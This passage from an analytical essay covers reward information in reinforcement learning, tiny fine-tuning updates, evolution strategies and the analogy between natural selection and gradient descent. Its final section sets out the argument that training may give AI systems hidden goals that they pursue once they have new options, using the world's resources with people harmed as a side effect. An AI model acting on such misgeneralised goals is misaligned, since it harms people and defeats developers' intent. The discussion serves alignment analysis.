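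The arithmetic is correct. At 12,000 tokens per attempt and a success rate of 50%, pretraining supplies 36,000 times as much information per token. At a success rate of 1%, the ratio is about 450,000. Ord's check on the figure of 3 bits is less convincing. He takes GPT-4 to have 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token if each parameter holds 32 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the result would be 1.6 bits. Storage space also doesn't measure how much a model has learned.

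The total for a whole training run is also small. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 5.3 million attempts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same series. The results of those attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a thousandth of the human genome's raw capacity. Pretraining on ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies nearly six million times as much.

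Ord himself warns against reading too much into such ratios, because some bits are more useful than others. Much internet text is of little use for any given task, whereas success or failure at the task is always relevant.

### Why so few bits can be enough

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict worked solutions word by word. A worked solution contains many choices that don't affect the answer, such as whether it begins with "First" or "To start". The training data doesn't mark which words matter, so the model has to learn them all.

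In reinforcement learning, k attempts at a problem supply at most k × H(p) bits, but all of those bits are about success. Whatever helps the model succeed tends to occur together with the reward, so its effect on the weights adds up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant wording mostly cancel out.

This explains why the bits are valuable, but a few thousand of them still couldn't teach a network English and arithmetic. They can be enough for a pretrained model partly because it is already close to success. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability p, and that training makes it give only its correct answers, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence between its new and old behaviour is then exactly log₂(1/p), or 1 bit if p was 50% and 6.6 bits if p was 1%. For an untrained network that has to produce one particular answer of 100 tokens, the divergence is about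 1,660 bits. Many different answers may be acceptable, but even if that reduced the divergence by 1,000 bits, the network would need around 2^660 attempts to find one.

### Updates of a few bytes

If a pretrained model needs only a small change, a short description of the change should be enough. Researchers can test this by restricting how many numbers training may adjust. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model's weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix W:

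new W = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. The rank is the number of columns in B.

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. Training only rank-1 corrections to the weights, with about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training every weight. In supervised fine-tuning on large sets of examples, low-rank corrections did worse than full training, apparently because they had too little capacity. The rank-1 result would be expected if reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but it was an easy test, because 3 million parameters at 16 bits each can hold 48 million bits, 150 times as many as the rewards could supply.

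Morris and colleagues set a much harder test with a method they call TinyLoRA:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and represent the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

The researchers applied this to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, using 7,500 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. The model went through the set three times, making four attempts at each problem each time, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward.

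| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. In a second experiment with harder problems, training 13 numbers raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of that gain.

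Part of the first result, the rise from 76%, may come from learning to present answers in the form that the checker expects, because in the second experiment the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before any training. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the result less impressive. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Size also mattered, as a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got less than a third of the full gain from 16 numbers. These results fit the idea that better prepared models need shorter updates, but they would be less interesting if the preparation were memorised test problems.

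Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the test beyond mathematics. They first trained a teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model, by ordinary reinforcement learning with about 102,000 attempts per subject. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The complete update took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for database queries. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

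These updates are so short that a bound related to the Occam bound guarantees that accuracy on new problems of the same kind will be within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The experiment shows how short a description of the finished skill can be. It doesn't show how few bits of reward are enough to find that skill, because the students received guidance on every token from teachers that had already found good solutions.

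It also bears on Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning deepens particular skills without making a model more capable in general. When Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three subjects, its guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's accuracy in nine of twelve cases. Training on mathematics helped most, especially with general knowledge. The checkers for these two subjects accept only answers in a particular format, so some of this transfer may just be learning the format.

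Supervised training can sometimes work with small updates too. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer, which is added to the model's internal state for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA. The researchers conclude that the original models already had the abilities and needed only the same adjustment for every input to use them.

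That is plausible for most of these tasks, but the vectors are large enough to store new information. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they contain about 40,000 numbers, or 640,000 bits at 16 bits each. Models could use them to learn an arbitrary cipher and a made-up table of words, neither of which can have been in their earlier training data. TinyLoRA's 208 bits can store much less new information.

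### Selection by chance

An even cruder search can find useful updates. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a pretrained model's weights often improve its performance on some task, and more often in larger models. In one test, each model received 1,000 random changes. Given the list of changes, ten bits are enough to specify the best one.

The paper's interpretation is that specialised experts surround a pretrained model in the space of possible weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation, that the gains can come from producing varied answers and then selecting or voting among them. They left the weights alone and added random amounts to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which worked as well as changing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks. Under either interpretation,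 a few bits of selection help only because good answers are already common.

### What the starting model contributes

How much a model learns from a reward can depend on how often it already produces the rewarded output. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for producing a particular line from a film. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies to produce the line more often and others to avoid it. The first group quickly learned to say it reliably, while the second never did. Among models without this preparation, one that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that initially produced it about 0.5% of the time failed to learn it.

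By the formula above, a trial supplies 0.22 bits at a success rate of 3.5% and 0.05 bits at 0.5%. That fivefold difference would explain slower learning better than complete failure, but common training methods widen it. They compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model gets no learning signal, as *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) points out. With eight attempts per group, 25% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 3.5%, but only 4% do when it is 0.5%.

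Reinforcement learning can fail to help even when the success rate is good. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which a model started with a 31% success rate, at which a trial can supply 0.9 bits. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning left the rate there, while 1,200 worked examples raised it to 79% on the harder problems. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after the worked examples added almost nothing. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, so comparing attempts gave the model little to learn from.

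Some gains need no information from the reward. Earlier researchers found that certain Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Clay and colleagues explain that a model's most likely answers come up most often and so receive the most reinforcement. If training covers only mathematics and these answers are usually right, this can raise the model's score. Performance got worse with random rewards on a broad mixture of prompts. The improvement in mathematics must therefore come from the model's prior.

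A weak prior hinders learning less when the reward gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviour they had almost never produced if the reward measured how close each attempt came. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 0.8 billion parameters did worst when only exact answers earned a reward and better when partly correct answers did too, even when the final test counted only exact answers. But whoever designs such a reward must know what progress looks like, and so supplies some of the missing knowledge.

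Theory supports this division of labour between the prior and the reward. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, for a simplified class of models, if the starting model rarely produces good answers, an algorithm can still use data efficiently but can't run quickly. Solomonoff's predictor is also efficient with data but not with computation. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving much on the starting model takes exponentially many checks in the worst case.

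AlphaZero learned chess and Go from random weights, but it had a much richer signal than one result per game. It played against itself, which kept its opponent at its own level and its chance of winning near 50%. At every position, it also searched through possible continuations and trained its network to predict the moves the search favoured. A language model with random weights has neither advantage when it attempts a mathematics problem. It would produce meaningless strings of tokens and fail every time.

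### A life as a single trial

Natural selection gets even less information from an animal's life than reinforcement learning gets from an attempt. If the number of offspring varies around an average of two by luck alone, the count contains about 2.5 bits, none of them about the animal's genes. On the assumptions used earlier for human ancestors, a breeding population of 10,000 can gain at most 200 bits per generation, or 0.02 bits per individual. A pass-or-fail trial with a success rate of 0.2% supplies about the same amount.

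The animal itself learns from a far richer stream of sensory data. Even at the earlier estimate of 1 to 2 bits a second for permanent memory, a person stores 3,600 to 7,200 bits an hour. A young heron that misses a fish also sees where the fish went and how far off its strike was. Innate rewards for food, warmth or company can give it partial credit long before it has any offspring.

Selection can make progress with so little information per trial partly because it rarely starts from a success rate near zero. Every animal inherits most of a working design from parents that managed to reproduce. The exceptions are traits that are useless until many parts are right, such as Hinton and Nowlan's network. There, learning let organisms with partly correct genes succeed fairly often, which created differences between individuals that selection could act on.

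## Whether natural selection is a form of gradient descent

Natural selection improves a design that already works by favouring some small variations over others. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, but it calculates the direction of each step. Under certain assumptions, selection moves on average in the direction gradient descent would, without calculating a gradient. These assumptions are strong, and the result leaves out most of what makes one optimisation method faster or better than another.

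### Small random steps that climb on average

Suppose that n numbers, x, describe an organism and that f(x) is its fitness. In each round, a parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, x + m, and only one of the two survives. The average result follows in four steps:

1. The mutation m is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average is zero.
2. If m is small, the mutant's fitness differs from the parent's by about g·m = g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + …, where g is the gradient of f.
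3. The fitter of the two survives slightly more often. The mutant's chance of survival is ½ + s(g·m), where s is a positive number that measures the strength of selection.
4. The average step is the average of m × [½ + s(g·m)]. The part with ½ averages to zero. So do the products of different components of m, because mutations are symmetric, and only the squares remain.

This gives

average step = s σ² g

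where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each direction. For example, take a single number that mutates by +0.1 or −0.1, a fitness slope of 2 and s = 0.25. Upward mutants survive 55% of the time and downward mutants 45%. The average step is ½ × 0.1 × 0.55 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.005, which equals 0.25 × 0.01 × 2.

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, published a more general proof of this kind in 2022. A year earlier, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues had shown that a neural network whose weights mutate at random approximately follows gradient descent with added noise. Results like these link selection to gradients mathematically, which supports Buckman's comparison of training to evolution.

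Sourbut explicitly assumes that the genome consists of a fixed number of continuous quantities, that fitness depends only on the genome and never changes, that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in all directions, and that individuals don't exchange genes. None of these is strictly true of living things. For instance, if mutations are more likely in some directions, the average step is biased towards those directions and away from the gradient.

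He could relax two of the assumptions. The proof also holds for a whole population if each mutation either takes over or dies out before the next one arises. In another version, many mutations spread at once through a population that recombines its genes, provided that each is too small to affect the others' chances of spreading. That version still assumes that the fitness function is fixed and that no new species form.

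### Objections to calling the two equivalent

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to Sourbut's claim of equivalence with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training networks on small random batches of data. In SGD, the noise comes from the choice of examples. Suppose each example pushes two weights either both up or both down, and the average push is zero. The two weights will then wander together. In Sourbut's model they would wander independently, because the noise comes from mutation.

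The step sizes also differ. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, while in Sourbut's model the multiplier can depend on how steep the slope is. The multiplier is constant in the derivation above only because the chance of survival is proportional to the difference in fitness. If the fitter variant always won, the average step would be as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

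nostalgebraist's most damaging objection is that the proof could hardly have come out otherwise. Everything in the model is symmetric except fitness, and vanishingly small mutations can detect only its slope. The gradient is therefore the only direction in which the average step could point. Almost any symmetric local search would pass the same test, so passing it says little about natural selection in particular. In practice, SGD also works with steps large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, which the proof leaves out.

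Sourbut replied that the noise in selection can resemble the noise in SGD. If each generation faces a different sample of environments, just as each training step uses a different batch of examples, two traits may rise and fall together. He also pointed out that engineers often use methods that change the step size, such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Selection could belong to this family without matching plain SGD exactly, and he doubted that the differences within the family matter for the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist answered that engineers keep inventing such methods because the differences matter. Adam is often much faster than plain SGD, and the two can arrive at solutions with different properties.

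The reply about environments is reasonable, but it adds a source of noise that the proof doesn't contain. The proof establishes only the average direction of change. That refutes the idea that a process has to calculate a gradient to follow one, but predictions about how fast selection proceeds, or which of many good solutions it will reach, need separate evidence. Sourbut largely agrees, since he expects specific evidence about a system to outweigh the analogy whenever it is available.

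### The gradient in population genetics

Biologists had found gradients in evolution long before this debate. They started from populations instead of single mutants, using an equation that George Price published in 1970:

change in the average of θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is a trait such as beak length, w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δθ is the average θ of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own θ. The first term, a covariance, is the change that occurs because individuals with some values of the trait leave more offspring than others. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, taken over all offspring.

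Suppose half the birds in a population have 10-millimetre beaks and leave 10% fewer offspring than average, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave 10% more. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the average beak grows by 0.1 millimetres. This increase equals the variance of beak length (1 square millimetre) times the slope of fitness (0.1 per millimetre). If offspring had beaks 0.02 millimetres shorter than their parents', the average would grow by only 0.08 millimetres.

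In the 1970s Russell Lande wrote the version for many traits at once:

change in average traits = G × gradient of log mean fitness

In Lande's equation, G is a table of the variances of the traits and the covariances between them. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives the equation from the Price equation by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness changes almost linearly with the traits over the range of the population. Lande's equation describes gradient ascent with a different step size for each direction. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of the first trait and doesn't depend on the second, the first trait increases by 0.1 and the second by 0.05. A population with no variation in some direction can't move in that direction, however steep the slope.

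Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this form to most methods of optimisation:

change in parameters = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M rescales movement in different directions, the bias b is any change that the force doesn't directly cause, and ξ is noise.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias |
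|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness across the population | Covariance of traits | Average difference between offspring and parents |
| Gradient descent | Gradient | Same in all directions | None |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None |
| Adam | Gradient | Rescaling based on past gradients | Momentum from past steps |

The slope of fitness across a population becomes an ordinary gradient when the population's members are nearly alike. Natural selection and gradient descent therefore appear to be two cases of one formula.

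### What a shared formula can establish

Frank writes that this law "is not an empirical hypothesis". It follows from the Price equation, which is true by definition. Relative fitness w is each type's new share of the population divided by its old share, so any change will fit the first term. Being able to write two processes this way is therefore not evidence that they behave alike. The formula is still useful for comparing them because it shows where to look for differences.

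In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) criticises Frank's law for classifying methods without showing what biological process could carry them out, and for adding noise without deriving it. He thinks the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues' result is sound, but that the result is of little use to biologists because it borrows its rule for accepting mutations from physics. He prefers a 2023 derivation by Kucharavy and colleagues, who obtained SGD from a standard model in population genetics. They relate networks that tolerate small changes in their weights to the "survival of the flattest", in which a high mutation rate favours genotypes with fit neighbours over those that have the highest fitness themselves.

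Grimmer's own model is an asexual population with continuous genotypes, whose fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. Simulating everyone would be too costly, so he follows a small, narrow part of the population. Its average moves by its covariance times the gradient of log fitness, as in Lande's equation. Mutation also makes the group more varied in each generation. To keep it narrow, the simulation picks a random subgroup, whose average differs a little from that of the whole group. The variance of this random shift must satisfy

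W = μ² − (new variance − old variance)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds. If μ² is 0.01 and the group's variance stays constant, W is 0.01. If the variance grows by 0.004, W is 0.006. This is the approximate form of the rule for a single trait.

Grimmer can choose any subgroup, because asexual lineages never mix and he can add them up to recover the whole population. He can therefore choose the variance to match whichever metric an optimiser uses. With the right noise, SGD and several versions of Newton's method become faithful simulations of an evolving population. Adam does too, but only after a change to its momentum term.

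This result is stronger than Frank's because it begins with births, deaths and mutations. But it relies on being free to choose which individuals to follow. If different choices let several optimisers describe the same population, a match with any one of them shows that engineers can use these optimisers to simulate evolution, but it isn't a discovery about how evolution works.

Natural selection also stops matching gradient descent when a population is widely spread. In one of Grimmer's examples, a population lives in a maze where the walls kill and everyone in the corridors is equally fit. Plain gradient descent would stop in a corridor because the gradient there is zero, but the population keeps spreading through mutation until some of its members find the exit.

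Vanchurin suggests that measuring how the metric relates to the noise could show which optimiser evolution most resembles, because plain SGD, Adam and natural gradient descent each imply a different relationship. Biologists have measured the covariance of traits in many species, but nobody has directly measured the noise, so this empirical question remains open.

Much of the resemblance can also be explained more simply, because evolution and gradient descent both keep partial progress. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, treats natural selection as one of many processes that vary at random and tend to keep improvements. His example is a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one guess per second, finding the right phrase by spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, ten minutes is enough. The search gains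 this advantage by keeping the correct wheels. It has only one lock, with no population or reproduction, and it has no gradient because letters are discrete.

### The price of guessing

The two processes differ greatly in efficiency. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradient, works backwards from the loss and reuses intermediate results. It finds how fast the loss changes with each weight, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Changing a billion weights one at a time to measure each one's effect would take a billion runs.

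A random mutation is a very poor substitute for a step along the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. With n parameters, a direction's squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/n with any one axis, and the gradient can be chosen as one of the axes. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√n in size, or 0.00003 for a billion parameters. A small random step, even in the better of the two opposite directions, typically gains about 1/30,000 as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

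Averaging many mutations, each weighted by its success, gives a direction closer to the gradient. If fitness is close to linear, the cosine between the average of N mutations in n dimensions and the gradient is about √(N/(N + n)). With a billion parameters, reaching a cosine of 0.1 would take testing about 10 million mutations.

This hardly matters in small systems. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov, 2025) simulated mixtures of molecules that bind in pairs and trained them to distinguish three chemical cocktails. Each generation, the binding strengths were changed at random and the best variant was kept. After 400 generations the mixture could reliably distinguish the cocktails, and across the paper's comparisons its performance closely tracked that of gradient descent. By the calculation above, though, such a search should be hopeless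 in a large language model.

### Evolution strategies in large language models

Recent experiments suggest that it isn't hopeless. Engineers have used evolution strategies since the 1960s, when the original method compared a parent with a single mutant and kept the better one. Modern versions combine the results of many mutants:

1. Make N copies of the current model and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
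2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Move the current model by the average of the noise, weighting each copy's noise by how far its score was above or below the mean.

Copies that scored below the mean have negative weights in the last step, so the update moves the model away from them. Up to a scale factor, the update is the covariance between score and mutation, which is the first term of the Price equation.

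Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to train every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task, Countdown, was to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

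| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods scored the same total number of attempts. Evolution strategies used only 30 copies per step, although earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. With 30 copies and 7.6 billion parameters, the formula gives a cosine of 0.00006.

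The comparison with reinforcement learning is less surprising than it looks because reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt, as the previous section explained. Backpropagation therefore calculates the exact gradient of a very noisy estimate. The experiment doesn't show that random mutations can compete with backpropagation when every token supplies a training signal.

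Qiu and colleagues suggest that small populations may work because fine-tuning needs few dimensions. This is consistent with the results of Morris and colleagues, who improved a model's mathematics by training 13 numbers. If only 200 directions affected the score, an update from 30 copies would have a cosine of about 0.36 with the gradient among those directions. Movement in the billions of other directions would not change the score.

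That last assumption is too simple. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, followed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown and on 4×4 Sudoku. At first, many of the 30 randomly changed copies were better than their parent. Partway through training, almost every copy was worse, yet the parent kept improving. By the end of the Sudoku run, copies typically scored several standard deviations below the parent.

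The explanation depends on the length of the step. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the random changes are almost equally long, so they do about the same amount of general damage. Suppose that this damage lowers the model's score by 10 points, and that the particular direction of each change adds or subtracts up to 2. All the copies then score 8 to 12 points below the parent, but the best of them still changed in a useful direction. Shortening the step reduces the damage with the square of the length, but reduces the benefit only in proportion to the length. A step a tenth as long in the best direction loses 0.1 points to damage and gains 0.2 from its direction, so the score rises by 0.1. With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, their formula makes the noisy part of the update about an eleventh as long as a single random change, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

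Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with a shortened step. The model improved, but less than it did with the full average. When the random changes were smaller, more copies beat the parent, but overall progress was slower because the differences between copies were harder to detect.

Evolution strategies also differ from natural selection in how they produce the next parent. An engineer can place the next parent at a point that no member of the population occupies. An asexual lineage continues through its actual members, so if every mutant were worse than its parent, selection could only preserve the parent.

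Larger populations help to show how much fine-tuning depends on earlier training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that replaces full random changes to each weight matrix with the product of two thin random matrices. This makes testing large populations about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Twelve hours of training on 32 processors raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 7% to 33% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on the harder HMMT.

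They also proved that the expected update approaches the true gradient if the random changes shrink fast enough as the number of parameters grows. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that for quadratic functions the expected update equals the gradient regardless of the size of the changes. In a simplified model, the thin matrices add 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for layers 4,096 units wide.

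Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small language model from random weights. With 1,048,576 variants per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of another design trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, but training took about 180 times as many processor-hours. With a population of two, the loss was far worse. So a population of 30 can be enough to adjust a trained model, but reaching this loss from scratch took over a million variants per step, even for a tiny network.

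The low-dimension explanation is probably right in part. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that a search through all the weights can move a model far from its starting point with little progress in the useful direction. Its method searches only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. The gap between random mutation and backpropagation therefore depends on how many directions matter and how much preparation came before the search, as well as on the number of parameters.

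### Why both processes favour simple outcomes

The closest resemblance between evolution and network training may be that many DNA sequences give the same molecular shape, just as many sets of weights make a network give the same answers. Outcomes that arise from more sequences or sets of weights are easier to find, whatever the search method, so this resemblance has little to do with gradients.

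Simple outcomes tend to have more settings behind them. Suppose that a genome has 100 binary letters, and that one structure needs 20 of them to be right while another needs 50. The first arises from 2⁸⁰ genomes and the second from 2⁵⁰, so a random genome is about a billion times as likely to produce the first. Ard Louis and his colleagues, who have studied this effect in both biology and machine learning, express it as an upper limit:

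P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that random settings produce the outcome x, K(x) is an estimate of the description length of x, and a and b are constants for the system. Since the formula gives only an upper limit on P(x), some simple outcomes can still be rare.

Johnston and colleagues, including Louis, tested the prediction in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). They found the expected bias toward simplicity in protein complexes, the folded shapes of RNA and a model of gene regulation. Symmetric structures are simple because a short description of one part can be reused. A ring of identical proteins, for example, needs only one kind of joint. Mutation alone would make such symmetry appear far more often than less regular shapes, even if it didn't help survival.

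Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found a similar bias in neural networks in 2019. They gave a small network random weights ten billion times and recorded which yes-or-no rule it computed for seven binary inputs. If all 2¹²⁸ such rules were equally likely, a repeat would be extremely improbable. But some rules came up many times, and the common ones were simple.

In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether SGD tends to find the same solutions as random sampling of weights. For various networks and datasets, they estimated how often SGD arrived at a particular set of answers on unseen examples. They compared this with the probability that random weights that fit the training data would give the same answers. The two were closely correlated. SGD finds good weights vastly faster than random sampling would, but which solution it finds seems to depend mainly on how many weight settings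 produce each one. Training choices such as batch size had smaller effects.

This supports the comparison between evolution and training better than a shared formula does, because it rests on measured outcomes that could have turned out differently. The similarity is still limited. A structure that is simple for growing tissue may be complicated for a neural network, as expected from the earlier discussion of description languages. Selection can also overcome the bias if it favours a complex outcome strongly enough and mutation produces the intermediate steps.

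### Differences that no update rule captures

An update rule describes changes to a set of numbers whose meaning stays fixed. In animals, development determines what a genetic change does. One mutation may lengthen all four limbs because the same genes help to build each of them, so mutations that are evenly distributed in DNA can produce some bodily changes more often than others. Lande's equation allows for this through the covariance of traits, but that covariance changes as development evolves. A mutation can also add neurons or alter the rule by which they learn, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts a network's weights without changing its architecture or learning rule.

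Through recombination, a child gets roughly half its letters from each parent at the places where their genomes differ, so it may differ from either parent at a great many places at once, rather than by a small step. A child can usually survive so many differences only because both parents' genes have already worked alongside similar genes. Recombination speeds up the gain of information, as in MacKay's model, but it also breaks up combinations of genes that work only as a set. Grimmer's proof excludes recombination because it would mix his separate lineages, and Sourbut's includes it only for mutations that don't affect one another.

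An organism's environment also includes other organisms, which evolve too. When males are rare, parents who have more sons gain more grandchildren. As their descendants spread, males become common and the advantage disappears. The population's own evolution has changed the fitness landscape. Sourbut therefore compares evolution as a whole to self-play, the method AlphaZero learned by, and claims a resemblance to SGD only over short stretches.

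Some populations have no fitness peak to climb. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described side-blotched lizards whose males follow three mating strategies. Aggressive males with large territories displace males that guard their mates, mate-guarders keep out males that sneak in to breed, and sneakers succeed in territories too large for the aggressive males to watch. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, and then gives way to the next. Selection acts throughout this cycle, but because the population keeps returning to where it started, no fixed measure of fitness can rise at every step.

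## What the comparison supports about the goals and sudden gains of AI systems

Selection can steadily raise fitness without producing animals that care about fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this fact in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that training won't reliably give AI systems the goals that developers reward. Soares has also used human history to predict a sudden gain in AI capabilities. The two inferences need separate treatment because a system could acquire the wrong goals gradually, or suddenly become far more capable and keep the right ones.

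### Why people don't pursue fitness

Many people assume that if developers keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, they will end up with friendly AIs. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains, the book answers this with a cautionary tale about evolution. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection kept genes by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies that an animal passes on directly or by helping its relatives.
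2. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Genes that made them enjoy sweet food and sex left more copies, so selection built in those desires instead.
3. While people lived as hunter-gatherers, acting on these desires usually raised their fitness too.
4. Once people could reason and invent, they created contraception and ice cream, which satisfy the desires without raising fitness. People generally followed the desires.
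5. Gradient descent also adjusts a system's inner workings according to its outward behaviour. Training for helpfulness may therefore produce desires that merely accompany helpfulness during training, and the system may act on them once it has new options.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that AI systems that didn't care about people would use the world's resources for their own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

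The fifth step doesn't really need support from evolution. If two goals lead to the same action in every training case, we can't tell from the training results which goal the system has. Even if the goals would lead to different actions in one case out of 10,000, a run of 10,000 random cases has a 37% chance of including no such case. If training includes no such case, the learner's inductive bias determines which goal it acquires.

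Greater ability may not correct a wrong goal either. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that experience tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. A goal that differs from the intended one causes no such failures, so a system could become steadily better at science while keeping it. Developers can supply the missing correction, but only in cases that they see and judge correctly.

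Some critics doubt that human behaviour has moved very far from what promotes genetic fitness. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day colonise space. Byrnes says they accept that most countries have well under the 2.1 births per woman needed to maintain their populations. Cannell and Grace may be right that humans have done tolerably well so far in terms of fitness. But the argument about goals requires only that people don't seek fitness for its own sake, and hardly anyone disputes that. Byrnes notes that people who did would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

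### What developers can do that evolution could not

Developers choose both the data and the rewards, so some critics compare training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. People bred dogs to get on with humans, and mostly succeeded. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release the hormone oxytocin when they see a human face. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if the smartest friendly people carefully supervised a breeding programme for friendliness, it would plausibly keep working until what it bred was far more capable than any human today.

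Breeding shares a weakness with natural selection because breeders also judge animals by how they behave. Lande's equation implies that selecting for one trait also changes every other trait that varies with it, so breeding for friendliness brings other changes too. A dog with superhuman intelligence might devote itself to producing ideal owners and have no use for actual people. The success of dog breeding is good evidence that people can shape an animal's behaviour in familiar conditions, but much weaker evidence about what the animal would do with powers that no breeder has tested.

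Developers have a further advantage, because their systems can represent the intended goal. A genome contains no concept of fitness, and if Turner's argument about learned concepts is right, genes could not have attached a desire to a learned concept of fitness either. A language model can define inclusive fitness and describe in detail what its developers want. Since gradient descent adjusts every weight, it can in principle connect that description to the model's behaviour.

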